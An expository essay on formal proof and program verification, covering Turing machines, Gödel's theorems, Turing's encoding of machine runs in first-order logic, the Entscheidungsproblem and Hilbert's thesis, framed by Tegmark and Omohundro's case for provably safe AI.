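# Formal Proof and the Limits of Verifying What Computers Do

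## What does it mean to verify a computation, and what is proof said to cover?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computing system does what its designers require. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that only formal verification can guarantee human control over very capable AI. As part of their case, they infer from the completeness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929, that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.

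The inference goes from a theorem about logic to a claim about machines. Judging it requires a fairly exact idea of how mathematicians define a computer, what counts as a proof, and what kind of statement about a machine someone might want to prove.

### Three claims about one valve

A program might control a relief valve on a boiler. A sensor sends it the steam pressure as a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and the program outputs "open" or "shut" for each reading. The designers require it to output "open" whenever the reading is above 800. That requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do or avoid.

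Verifying this arrangement could mean checking any of three kinds of claim. An output claim is about a single run, for example that the program answers "open" when given the reading 850. A behaviour claim is about all runs, for example that the program never answers "shut" to a reading above 800 on any permitted sequence of readings. A deployment claim is about the physical system in its surroundings, for example that this boiler, with this sensor, valve and program, will not burst in use.

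People use the word "safe" for all of these, so they are easy to confuse. The behaviour claim can be true of a program, and the boiler may still burst because its valve has rusted shut. The claim can also be false even though the boiler never bursts, if the program goes wrong only on the reading 1,013 and the pressure never gets that high.

### What a Turing machine is

Claims about output and behaviour concern a program, apart from the hardware that runs it. The usual mathematical model of a program is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines it as a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and follows a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, whether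 to move one square left or right, and which state to enter. The current state and scanned symbol completely determine the next step.

A simple machine might have a table of only two rules. In state 1, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state 1. Started on a blank tape, it writes 0101 and so on forever. A machine with a slightly larger table can add two numbers. To add 3 and 4, the user writes four strokes, a gap and five strokes (a number n takes n + 1 strokes, so that zero has one). The machine fills the gap and erases two strokes, leaving eight, which stands for 7. It then enters a state that has no rules and halts.

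Turing wanted his machines to print the endless digits of a real number, so he considered a machine that stopped to be faulty. The logician Emil Post added the halting state. The valve program needs both ideas. It has to run for as long as the boiler does, but it also has to finish its calculation for each reading, because a program that computes forever on the reading 850 never opens the valve. It matters for verification that running a machine for long enough will show that it halts, if it does, but can't show that it never will. A machine that hasn't halted after a year might still halt the next day.

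The tape has no end, and the definition sets no time limit. Both idealisations are deliberate, so that a function doesn't count as uncomputable just because a computer runs out of memory. Some functions that are computable in this sense may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Real computers have finitely many states, and Tegmark and Omohundro rely on this fact.

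The Church-Turing thesis is the justification for using a device as primitive as the Turing machine to model all computation. It holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out a fairly definite meaning for "by rote". The method consists of finitely many exact instructions, it gives the result in finitely many steps, and a person with paper and pencil could follow it without any insight. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because calculation by rote is an informal notion. But the rival definitions of computability from the 1930s all picked out the same functions, and nobody has found a counterexample.

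### Theories, models and proofs

First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "for all" and "there exists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) builds the language from names, variables, and letters for properties and relations. "First-order" means that "for all" and "there exists" range over individuals, such as numbers or sensor readings, and not over their properties. The language is sparse, but according to Hilbert's thesis it can express every mathematical argument.

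A first-order theory consists of some axioms in this language and everything that follows from them. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) uses a small theory called Robinson arithmetic. Its seven axioms govern zero, addition, multiplication and the successor Sx, which is the number after x. One axiom is that no number has zero as its successor. Others are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y).

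A formal proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of them an axiom or the result of applying a stated rule to earlier ones. Here is a proof in Robinson arithmetic that some number differs from zero:

1. For all x, Sx ≠ 0. (Axiom.)
2. S0 ≠ 0. (From line 1, with 0 in place of x.)
3. There exists a y such that y ≠ 0. (From line 2, since S0 is such a y.)

A machine can check each step of a formal proof by matching symbols against a rule. Oberhoff gives a proof checker in a few lines of pseudocode. It goes through the proof in order and rejects it if any line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines, or if the last line is not the formula in question. Otherwise, it accepts the proof. Real checkers are not much longer. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the proof system MetaMath. The checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the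 proof. Finding a proof is harder, because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the intended model of Robinson arithmetic, the one its axioms were written to describe. The hours on a clock face, numbered from 0 to 11, are not a model of it, because the hour after 11 is 0, which makes line 1 false. The proof above therefore establishes nothing about clocks, even though its last line happens to be true of them.

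Two results connect proofs with models. Soundness means that the rules of proof never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so anything provable from a theory's axioms is true in every model of that theory. The completeness theorem is the converse, that anything true in every model of a first-order theory has a formal proof from that theory. It was the main theorem of Gödel's doctoral dissertation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*.

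The completeness theorem implies that any sentence that has no proof from the axioms is false in some model of them. Tegmark and Omohundro use the theorem in this form.

Robinson arithmetic is too weak to prove that x + y = y + x, as Oberhoff notes. By the completeness theorem, its seven axioms therefore have a model in which the order of addition matters. One such model adds two extra objects, a and b, to the ordinary numbers, and each is its own successor. Any sum with an extra object on the right equals that object, and an extra object plus an ordinary number equals the extra object. With similar rules for multiplication, all seven axioms hold, but a + b = b and b + a = a.

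No pair of ordinary numbers breaks the law. The unprovable sentence does fail, as the theorem requires, but only for objects the axioms were not meant to describe. A stronger theory solves the problem in this case. Peano arithmetic adds the principle of induction (if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then all numbers have it). Induction makes the law of order provable, so the structure with a and b is no longer a model.

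### Two senses of "complete"

In 1931 Gödel showed that adding axioms cannot rule out every such stray structure, even for arithmetic. His first incompleteness theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states it, is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has a sentence it can neither prove nor refute. (A consistent system never proves both a sentence and its negation.) Robinson arithmetic is already enough. The second incompleteness theorem, which requires slightly more arithmetic, is that no such system can prove its own consistency.

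In Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a "formal system" must be one in which a machine can recognise the axioms and check the proofs. In 1931 there was no agreed definition of "machine", and it was unclear how generally the theorems applied. Gödel later credited Turing with resolving this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Did the Incompleteness Theorems Refute Hilbert’s Program?*, it was largely Turing's definition of a formal system that convinced Gödel his results were fully general.

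The idea behind the first theorem fits into a paragraph. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, and one can code strings as numbers, so a system that handles arithmetic can also handle statements about its own proofs. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which the system proves the following equivalence: G holds if and only if G has no proof in the system. Suppose there were a proof of G. The system could verify that this proof exists, since checking a given proof is routine arithmetic, and it would then have to prove the negation of G as well. So a consistent system has no proof of G. And since G amounts to the statement that no such proof exists, G is true of the ordinary numbers. (Showing that the system cannot refute G either takes a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency, or a different sentence that J. Barkley Rosser devised in 1936.)

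Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 and his incompleteness theorem of 1931 are compatible because they use "complete" in different senses. The completeness theorem is about a proof system, the rules of first-order logic, which suffice to derive everything that is true in all models of the axioms. The incompleteness theorem is about theories. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. A theory can be incomplete in this sense even though the rules of logic are complete in the first.

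The sentence G shows how the two results fit together. G is true in the intended model but has no proof, so by the completeness theorem there must be another model in which G is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a model must contain, besides the ordinary numbers, "infinite" ones that come after all of them, and one of these satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of G". It doesn't code an actual proof, because an actual proof is finite and has an ordinary number as its code. The objects a and b played the same role in the smaller example.

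Provability is always relative to a system, so the incompleteness theorems do not show that some truths are beyond proof altogether. Popular accounts often make that claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misunderstanding. Adding the unprovable sentence G to a system's axioms gives G a one-line proof, though the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence of its own. The theorems also do not apply to every theory. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and so is the first-order theory of the real numbers with both operations. For each, an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is provable.

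Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses. It can describe a single sentence, like G, in a given system, or a class of questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Calling the single sentence "unprovable and irrefutable" is clearer and leaves "undecidable" for classes of questions.

### Testing, proof and other evidence

An engineer who wants to test the boiler program runs it on chosen readings and compares the answers with the specification. A single run is enough to settle the output claim, provided the computer executed the program faithfully. A single wrong answer refutes the behaviour claim, but whether testing can confirm it depends on how many cases there are.

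If the program's answer depends only on the current reading, there are 1,024 cases, and the engineer can test every one. Such exhaustive testing is a proof by cases. But if the program also stores the last ten readings, perhaps to smooth out noise, and its answer may depend on all of them, there are about 10^30 sequences to test. At a billion tests a second, that would take roughly forty trillion years.

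A proof can cover all 10^30 sequences in a few lines if the program's structure allows it. Suppose the program's first instruction compares the present reading with 800 and answers "open" if the reading is larger, whatever the memory holds. Then for any reading above 800 and any history, the comparison succeeds and the program answers "open". This argument covers every sequence without checking each one, which is the advantage of proof over testing for claims about behaviour. However, whoever writes the proof needs the text of the program and an exact account of what each instruction does, while a tester can work without seeing inside the program. The proof is also only as good as the specification. If the safe limit was 700, the theorem is still true, but the boiler is in danger at readings between 700 and 800.

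Tegmark and Omohundro rank proof well above everything else people rely on, such as the program's record on other boilers, the supplier's reputation, an inspector's opinion, or tests on a random sample. Their reason is that an adversary can manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. They hold that passing evaluations for known risks is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They also deny that an absence of evidence of risk is evidence of its absence, which is too strong as a general rule. If the valve program failed on one reading in a hundred, the chance that a thousand random tests would all miss the fault is about 1 in 23,000, so passing those tests is evidence against such a fault. It is very weak evidence against a fault that only one sequence in 10^30 triggers, when an adversary is looking for that sequence. Tegmark and Omohundro are worried about this second case, which makes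 their ranking more reasonable than their general claim about absence of evidence.

The deployment claim is different because the program and the rules of its programming language contain nothing about boilers or bursting. An engineer can add axioms about them: the sensor is accurate to within five units, the valve opens within a second of the command, and the pressure rises no faster than a certain rate. Together with the behaviour claim, these axioms may well yield a proof that the pressure stays below the bursting point. By soundness, that conclusion is true in every model of the axioms. The engineer has to take measurements to find out whether the actual boiler is one of those models.

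Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and their problems for future research include bounding the error in such approximations and deriving from those bounds practical limits on what the hardware will do. Even with those bounds, someone would still have to inspect the sensor itself.

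## How does the run of a machine become a proof?

If a program halts with a certain answer, there is a formal proof that it does, and anyone with enough time can write the proof down by following the run. *On Computable Numbers* (Turing, 1936) introduced this method and used it to show that no algorithm can decide which formulas of first-order logic are provable. Two sections earlier, Turing argued that his machines can carry out any calculation a person can do by rote, and one of his arguments already treats calculation as a kind of proof.

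### A person working by rote

In 1936 the word "computer" meant a person who calculated, often for a living. Turing's argument I is about what such a person does.

The person writes symbols on squared paper. Turing assumes that there are only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would differ too little for anyone to tell them apart. This assumption restricts little, since a sequence of symbols can serve as a new one, as the digits of 17 do. But a long sequence can't be recognized at a glance as a single symbol can. To tell whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number, the person has to compare them figure by figure.

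For similar reasons, the person can take in at most B squares at once, and any newly observed square must be within L squares of one already in view. Only finitely many of the person's states of mind matter to the work. At each moment, the state of mind and the symbols in view determine what the person does next. Turing splits the work into simple operations, each of which either changes a single symbol in view or moves the person's attention, and may also change the state of mind.

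He then describes a machine that scans B squares, moves up to L squares at a time, and has one internal state for each of the person's states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine can imitate this machine by taking several small steps for each large one. So a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person with these limits can.

The last part is ordinary mathematics. The list of limits is more open to doubt, and Turing described his argument for it as a direct appeal to intuition.

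Turing replaced the sheet of paper with a tape on the grounds that nothing essential depends on the sheet's having two dimensions. Robin Gandy, his student and friend, thought this was too quick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying it is "not totally obvious" that a calculation in two or three dimensions can go onto a tape with its steps still local. Two squares that touch on the sheet may end up far apart on the tape. However, this seems only to make the calculation slower. The machine can store each symbol with its row and column numbers, and when the person would look one square up, it can search the tape for the entry with the right numbers. The search may be long, but it ends, and every step of it is local.

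Gödel had called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt", but in 1972 he objected to its treatment of states of mind. He argued that Turing had disregarded the fact that "mind, in its use, is not static, but constantly developing", and that the number of distinguishable states might therefore grow towards infinity.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to worries about states of mind. One is that however rich a state of mind is, its effect on the calculation fits into a finite table, which lists the simple operation that follows each possible view of the squares. With finitely many states there are finitely many tables, and a machine can hold them all on its tape. This helps against someone who thinks that states of mind have mysterious powers, but it doesn't answer Gödel, who questioned the assumption that the number of states is finite.

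The other reply is Turing's own argument III. He imagines a person who does one step of the calculation at a sitting, then goes away and forgets about it. Before leaving, the person writes a note with enough instructions to carry out the next step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the paper now determine each step, so the argument no longer needs states of mind. There can be infinitely many different notes, as long as one fixed rule leads from each situation to the next. If that rule keeps changing, and no further rule governs the changes, the person is not calculating by rote, though they may be doing excellent mathematics.

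Floyd (2023), in *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, defends Turing along similar lines. On this reading, Turing's limits are conditions for a calculation that other people can repeat and agree on, not a theory of the mind. A symbol has to be recognisable at a glance because otherwise people would dispute the next step. Gödel may then be right about mathematicians at their most inventive without undermining the thesis about rote calculation.

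### Calculation as provability

Argument II starts from a different definition of "computable". Turing first shows that a machine can list every provable formula of Hilbert's functional calculus, an older name for first-order logic. Constructing a proof involves a series of choices, such as which axiom to write down or which rule to apply to which line, and these can be broken into choices between 0 and 1. Turing gives each series a number by putting a 1 in front and reading the result in binary. The choices 1, 0, 1 become 1101, which is 13. The machine carries out proof 1, proof 2, proof 3 and so on, and eventually reaches every provable formula.

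He then says that axioms define a sequence of 0s and 1s if they are consistent and, for each n, yield a proof either that the nth figure is 1 or that it is 0. For the sequence 010101..., suitable axioms are that the first figure is 0, that a 1 follows every 0, and that a 0 follows every 1, along with some basic facts about the succession of numbers.

A machine can compute any sequence defined in this way. To find the third figure, it writes down two candidate formulas, one for "the axioms imply that the third figure is 1" and one for "the axioms imply that the third figure is 0". It then lists provable formulas and compares each with the two candidates. When it finds a match, it prints the corresponding figure and goes on to the fourth. The search is very slow, but it always ends because we assume that one of the candidates is provable. Consistency ensures that they are not both provable.

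Conversely, axioms can define any sequence of 0s and 1s that a Turing machine computes, because they can describe the machine. The two definitions therefore cover the same sequences. This equivalence supports Turing's thesis for anyone who finds provability a more natural account of calculation than tapes and internal states.

Alonzo Church, the American logician who arrived at the thesis independently, had used a similar argument, which Gandy later called the "step-by-step" argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church counted a function F as effectively calculable if for every number m there is a number n such that "F(m) = n" is a theorem of some system of logic. He didn't choose a particular system. He only imposed conditions, including that every rule of inference must itself be an effectively calculable operation. From this he wanted to conclude that F is recursive,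 which means that one can build it up from simple arithmetical functions in certain standard ways. (The recursive functions turned out to be the ones that Turing machines compute.)

The conclusion follows if the rules of inference are recursive, but Church had required only that they be effectively calculable, which he said he would interpret to mean recursive. Yet his argument was meant to establish that everything effectively calculable is recursive. Wilfried Sieg, a logician who has written extensively about this history, called the step a "stumbling block" and the reasoning "semi-circular". According to the encyclopedia, the second description is too harsh, since Church never appealed to his thesis to justify the step and only gave examples of systems with recursive rules. That seems fair, but the examples don't show that every effectively calculable rule is recursive. Church's argument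 would not apply to a logic with a rule that people could follow by rote but that was not recursive.

Turing avoids the problem by choosing a single logic, first-order logic, whose rules everyone can inspect, so that he can describe a machine that applies them. His argument therefore covers only calculations that first-order logic can express. Saul Kripke later tried to cover the rest with Hilbert's thesis.

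### Writing a machine in first-order logic

Describing a machine by axioms requires predicates for its state, the position of its head and the contents of its tape at each moment. Turing used separate predicates for the state and the head's position. The version below follows the Open Logic Project, an open textbook, which combines the two into one predicate.

With a small change, the two-rule machine that writes 0101 and so on forever becomes one that halts. In state 1 on a blank square, it writes 0, moves right and goes to state 2. In state 2 on a blank square, it writes 1, moves right and goes to state 3. State 3 has no rules, so the machine halts after two steps with 01 on its tape.

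Let the squares be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting from the one where the machine begins, and let t be the number of steps so far. State1(x, t) means that after t steps the machine is in state 1 and is scanning square x, and similarly for State2 and State3. Blank(x, t) means that square x is blank after t steps, Zero(x, t) means that it contains the symbol 0, and One(x, t) means that it contains the symbol 1. Squares and times use the same numbers, so Sx is the square to the right of x, and St is the time one step after t.

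The axioms are as follows.

- **Start.** State1(0, 0). For all x, Blank(x, 0).
- **Rule 1.** For all x and t, if State1(x, t) and Blank(x, t), then Zero(x, St) and State2(Sx, St).
- **Rule 2.** For all x and t, if State2(x, t) and Blank(x, t), then One(x, St) and State3(Sx, St).
- **No other change.** For all x, y and t, if State1(x, t) or State2(x, t), and y ≠ x, then square y has the same symbol after St steps as after t steps.
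- **Numbers.** For all x, Sx ≠ 0. For all x and y, if Sx = Sy, then x = y.

The axiom about other squares is easy to forget because it seems obvious. Without it, the other axioms would allow square 1 to change when the machine writes on square 0.

Here is a derivation that the machine halts, with 1 for S0 and 2 for SS0. (A fully formal proof would split some of the lines into smaller steps.)

1. State1(0, 0). (Start.)
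2. Blank(0, 0). (Start, with 0 for x.)
3. State2(1, 1). (Rule 1, from lines 1 and 2.)
4. Blank(1, 0). (Start, with 1 for x.)
5. 1 ≠ 0. (Numbers.)
6. Blank(1, 1). (No other change, from lines 1, 4 and 5.)
7. State3(2, 2). (Rule 2, from lines 3 and 6.)
8. There are x and t such that State3(x, t). (From line 7.)

Turing's published proof went wrong at a step like line 5. His axioms didn't let him prove that different squares are distinct. For instance, they didn't rule out that the square two places along is also the next square. So he could never apply his clause about the squares that stay the same. Paul Bernays, a logician who had worked with Hilbert, pointed out the mistakes, and Turing published a correction that added a relation for when one number comes before another, along with axioms for that relation.

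### From the run to the derivation and back

The same recipe works for any Turing machine M. (A move to the left needs an axiom in which the machine scans Sx first and x afterwards, and one can always arrange for a machine to have a single halting state.) There are finitely many axioms, so joining them with "and" gives a single sentence A. Let H be the sentence "at some time M is in its halting state". Then M halts if and only if "if A, then H" is provable in first-order logic with no further axioms.

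Suppose first that M halts after N steps. For each n up to N, let C_n be a sentence that describes the full situation after n steps: the state, the scanned square, the symbol on each square the machine has visited, and that all other squares are blank. C_0 follows from the start axioms. Whenever C_n is derivable for n < N, so is C_(n+1). C_n supplies the state and symbol that the next rule requires, the rule's axiom gives the new state and symbol, and the axiom about other squares shows that they keep their symbols. Repeating this N times gives C_N, which includes that the machine is in its halting state, so H follows.

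Suppose someone has derived "if A, then H". We can interpret the predicates by what M actually does when it runs, using the ordinary numbers to label squares and times. Under this interpretation, every axiom in A is true, because the axioms describe the rules M follows. By soundness, "if A, then H" is also true. So H is true, which means M is in its halting state after some actual number of steps.

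In one direction of this argument, the run itself supplies the derivation, and in the other, soundness is enough, so neither direction uses the completeness theorem.

The method also applies to what the machine has on its tape when it halts, so every true output claim about a program in this idealised setting has a formal proof. For the boiler program, such a proof would go through each step from the reading 850 to the answer "open". It is in effect a transcript of the run, and at least as long. It is far less concise than the proof about all 10^30 sequences of readings, which didn't follow any particular run.

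### The Entscheidungsproblem

Turing developed the translation to settle the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), which David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had called the main problem of mathematical logic in 1928. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts that Hilbert and Ackermann wanted a procedure that determines in finitely many steps whether a given formula is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Turing and Church asked for a procedure that determines whether a formula is provable. By soundness and the completeness theorem, the valid formulas are exactly the provable ones, so a solution to either problem would solve the other.

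A mathematician who looks for a proof and finds none learns little, because she may have missed one. A decision procedure would remove this uncertainty by determining whether any given sentence follows from the first-order axioms for a branch of mathematics. It would also show whether the axioms are consistent by determining whether they imply a contradiction. Heinrich Behmann, a member of Hilbert's circle, compared such a procedure to the philosophers' stone. An engineer could have used it too, to check whether a claim about a program's behaviour follows from axioms for the program.

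By the 1930s logicians had procedures for parts of first-order logic, such as formulas in which every predicate applies to one thing at a time. Hilbert and Ackermann expected to find one for the whole. The mathematician G. H. Hardy didn't expect one, and he was glad, because he thought a mechanical set of rules for solving every problem would end mathematicians' work. John von Neumann also doubted that such a procedure existed, but admitted he had no idea how to prove that it didn't.

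Turing's proof combines the translation with an earlier result in his paper, that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. (The idea is that someone could otherwise build a machine that works out the answer about itself and then does the opposite.) The same holds for halting. Suppose there were a decision procedure for first-order logic. Given any machine M, a simple program could write out the sentence "if A, then H", and the procedure would determine whether it is provable. The sentence is provable exactly when M halts, so the procedure would also determine whether M halts. No procedure can do that for every M, so first-order logic has no decision procedure. Turing's own formula was about printing 0, but the reasoning is the same.

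Turing distinguished this result from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. If every sentence were either provable or refutable, we could decide whether a sentence is provable by running a machine that lists all provable formulas until it produced either the sentence or its negation. Gödel ruled out this procedure, but there could still have been another method for determining whether a system proves a sentence, refutes it or does neither. Turing showed that no such method exists. Gödel's first theorem also implies this result, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody noted this until Martin Davis did in 1965.

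Church had published his own proof a few months before Turing. Büchi (1962), in *Turing-Machines and the Entscheidungsproblem*, considered Turing's approach more direct but "rather involved", and set out to simplify it. The translation also influenced the theory of efficient computation. Dick and Ken (2018), in *Desperately Seeking Integers*, a post on their computing theory blog, point out that Stephen Cook imitated it for propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for all" or "there exists".

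Cook's version works because a machine with a fixed number of steps can reach only finitely many squares. A statement such as "after 3 steps, square 2 is blank" can then become a single true-or-false variable, with no need for quantifiers. The time limit also makes the question decidable, since one can try every combination of values to see whether any makes the resulting formula true. But the number of combinations doubles with each added variable, so finding the answer may take too long in practice. Cook showed that deciding whether such a formula can be made true is NP-complete, which means roughly that it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

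### Runs that never end

If M halts, the machine that lists all provable formulas will eventually list "if A, then H". If M runs forever, that sentence never appears, but someone watching the list can't tell whether it will still appear later. In this case, we would like a different proof, one that shows M never halts.

Suppose we undo the change to the example, so that the machine goes from state 2 back to state 1 and writes 010101... forever. No rule leads to state 3 any more, so the machine never gets there. But the axioms for its start, its rules, the unchanged squares and the numbers are too weak to prove that it never does.

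Bezhanishvili and Moss, in *Undecidability of First-Order Logic*, describe a structure that shows why the axioms can't prove that the machine is never in state 3. Besides the ordinary numbers, the structure contains a second line of objects that is endless in both directions, and it still satisfies the basic axioms about successors. The machine runs normally at the ordinary times. At all the extra times, it is in state 3 on a blank tape, scanning square 0. No extra time comes immediately after an ordinary one, so the rules never connect the two, and every axiom holds. Since the machine is sometimes in state 3 in this model, soundness rules out a proof that it never is.

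Adding the principle of induction makes it possible to prove that this machine never enters state 3. At the start, the machine is in state 1 or 2 and every square from its head onwards is blank. If this holds after t steps, it also holds after St steps. So it always holds, and given the further axiom that the machine is in only one state at a time, the machine is never in state 3. But no single system with machine-checkable proofs and only true theorems contains such a proof for every machine that runs forever.

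## Can every mathematical argument be written in first-order logic?

Turing's translation into first-order logic applies to the runs of machines. Mathematicians also make arguments about infinite sets, curved spaces and other objects that are not on any machine's tape. Hilbert's thesis is that first-order logic can express these arguments too.

Jon Barwise introduced the name in the *Handbook of Mathematical Logic* in 1977, following a suggestion by the logician Martin Davis. He wrote that many logicians would contend that "there is no logic beyond first-order logic". He meant that mathematicians who make all their assumptions explicit can always state them as first-order axioms, and that "provable in first-order logic" is the precise version of what mathematicians informally mean by "provable". Kahle (2019) recounts in *Is There a “Hilbert Thesis”?* that Barwise based the claim about axioms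 on experience and thought the claim about provability would then follow from the completeness theorem.

Barwise didn't recommend that anyone work this way. His example was the torsion groups, in which every element gives zero when added to itself enough times. The hours on a clock face form one, since twelve times any hour is 0. But "enough times" refers to a number, and the first-order axioms for groups are only about elements of the group. To define torsion groups in first-order logic, one has to add the natural numbers and axioms for them, which brings all of first-order number theory into a small piece of algebra.

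### Versions of the thesis

Berk (1982), in *Hilbert's Thesis*, separates three claims of increasing strength. The weakest, which he calls Leibniz's thesis, is that every acceptable mathematical argument is a proof, and that one can rewrite every proof as a derivation in some formal language. Frege's thesis adds that one language and one set of rules are enough for all proofs. Hilbert's thesis adds that first-order logic is enough. Saul Kripke used a weaker version of Hilbert's thesis, in which a language based on first-order logic can state the steps of any mathematical argument, whether or not its rules can prove them. He needed it only for the steps of computations.

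The axioms also differ. The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane, whom Hamami (2019) quotes in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, called a proof rigorous when someone has written it, or could write it, as a first-order derivation from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. This fixes one list of axioms for all of mathematics, whereas Barwise's version lets the axioms vary from proof to proof.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is a problem for Hilbert's thesis only if the thesis requires a fixed list of axioms. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A mathematician might still argue that ZFC is consistent because its axioms are all true of sets. That argument can't be derived in ZFC, but it can be derived in a stronger first-order theory with further axioms. Kahle points out that some philosophers have rejected Hilbert's thesis because of incompleteness, when their objection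 applies only to the version with fixed axioms.

The thesis becomes trivial if we can choose any axioms we like, because any first-order sentence has a one-line proof from itself. Berk raises a similar worry about language, that someone could "formalise" a complicated statement as the single letter p by stipulating that p is true whenever the statement is. He concludes that an adequate formalisation must also resemble the original in structure, although he admits it is unclear what this requires. For the same reason, the axioms should be assumptions the mathematician was already making.

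Hilbert probably didn't hold the thesis in Barwise's form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded second-order logic, in which "for all" can also range over properties, as indispensable. Kahle finds overwhelming evidence that Hilbert thought all of mathematics could in principle be formalised, but no text in which he limits this to first-order logic. Berk defends the name on different grounds, constructing an argument for the thesis from Hilbert's philosophy and a later theorem of Per Lindström. The theorem is roughly that first-order logic is the only logic with both a completeness theorem and the property that any theory with a model has one no larger than the set of natural numbers.

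### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Barwise's step from the completeness theorem to informal provability has a gap. The theorem concerns truth in all models, and logicians define a model as a set of objects with relations on it. Informally, a sentence is valid if it is true however we interpret its non-logical words and whatever objects it is about. Those objects might be too numerous to form a set, as the sets themselves are. Perhaps some sentence is true in every model but false of the universe of all sets.

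The logician Georg Kreisel closed this gap in 1967. His argument, which Dean and Kurokawa (2021) reconstruct in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, applies to any first-order sentence and has three premises:

1. If the sentence is provable, it is informally valid. This is soundness, which holds for structures of any size.
2. If it is informally valid, it is true in all set-sized models, since these are some of the structures that informal validity covers.
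3. If it is true in all set-sized models, it is provable. This is the completeness theorem.

The premises form a circle of implications, so the three notions apply to exactly the same sentences. In particular, a sentence that is false of the universe of all sets is also false in some ordinary model. Kreisel needed everyone to accept premises 1 and 2, but he didn't have to define "any structure whatever" exactly.

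*Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) gives a version that avoids set theory almost entirely. The argument "For every x there is a y such that y is R to x; so there is a y that is R to every x" has a true premise and a false conclusion if x and y are natural numbers and R means "larger than". This counterexample shows that the argument isn't valid, even to someone with no opinion about large infinite sets. The usual proof of the completeness theorem shows that every first-order argument without a formal proof has a counterexample made of natural numbers.

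The philosopher Hartry Field took Kreisel's squeezing argument to be about our intuitive notion of validity. Smith objects that this notion is too unsettled. People disagree about whether "The cup contains some water" implies "The cup contains some H2O", and about whether a contradiction implies everything, and ordinary usage doesn't settle either question. The argument works only after we have agreed that validity means preserving truth under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words. This seems right, but it is only a minor problem for Kreisel, because Dean and Kurokawa find that he was interested in validity as mathematicians use it and said little about everyday talk.

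The squeezing argument therefore settles which first-order sentences are valid. It doesn't show that all mathematical reasoning is first-order, because it applies only to sentences already in a first-order language. The claim that mathematicians can always express their reasoning in such a language still rests on experience, as it did for Barwise.

### Set theory as a common language

Much of that experience comes from set theory. The statement "there is a function that takes 0 to 1" seems to require a quantifier over functions, which first-order logic about numbers doesn't have. In set theory, one can define the ordered pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}}, and a function as a set of ordered pairs in which no two pairs have the same first member. The statement then becomes "there is a set that is a function and contains the pair (0, 1)". Functions are now sets, so a first-order quantifier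 over sets includes them. Mathematicians have found similar translations for almost everything they study.

Berk considers it circular to argue for Hilbert's thesis on the grounds that all mathematics reduces to set theory, which is a first-order theory. For that argument to work, the reduction must translate the statements of mathematics and also turn every acceptable argument into a derivation from the axioms. Anyone who doubts that first-order rules capture all good arguments will doubt that it can do the second. Actual derivations are better evidence, because a sceptic can check them.

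People write such derivations with proof assistants, such as the commonly used Isabelle/HOL and Lean, which are programs that help to construct a formal proof and contain a checker for it. Their users have built large libraries of formal mathematics. To measure how much longer a proof becomes when it is formalized, they use the de Bruijn factor, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, which is the size of the formal proof divided by the size of the informal original. They usually extract the original as plain text and compress both files before comparing them, to reduce the effect of layout.

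A formal proof is typically 4 times the size of the original, and 10 times is not unusual, according to Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026) in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*. Their own formal proof was slightly smaller than the original paper, even though it included a final step that the paper had left out. They attribute this to good automation and to a library that already contained the background theory. The original paper also included a bibliography and a literature review, which made the ratio lower. *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) gives a ratio of 5.6 for a harder case, a recent result in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that any large enough structure must contain.

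The expansion in these figures is modest. This matters because Hilbert's thesis could have been true only in principle, with formal proofs too long for anyone to write. The figures are somewhat selective, though, because nobody can compute a factor for a proof they failed to formalise.

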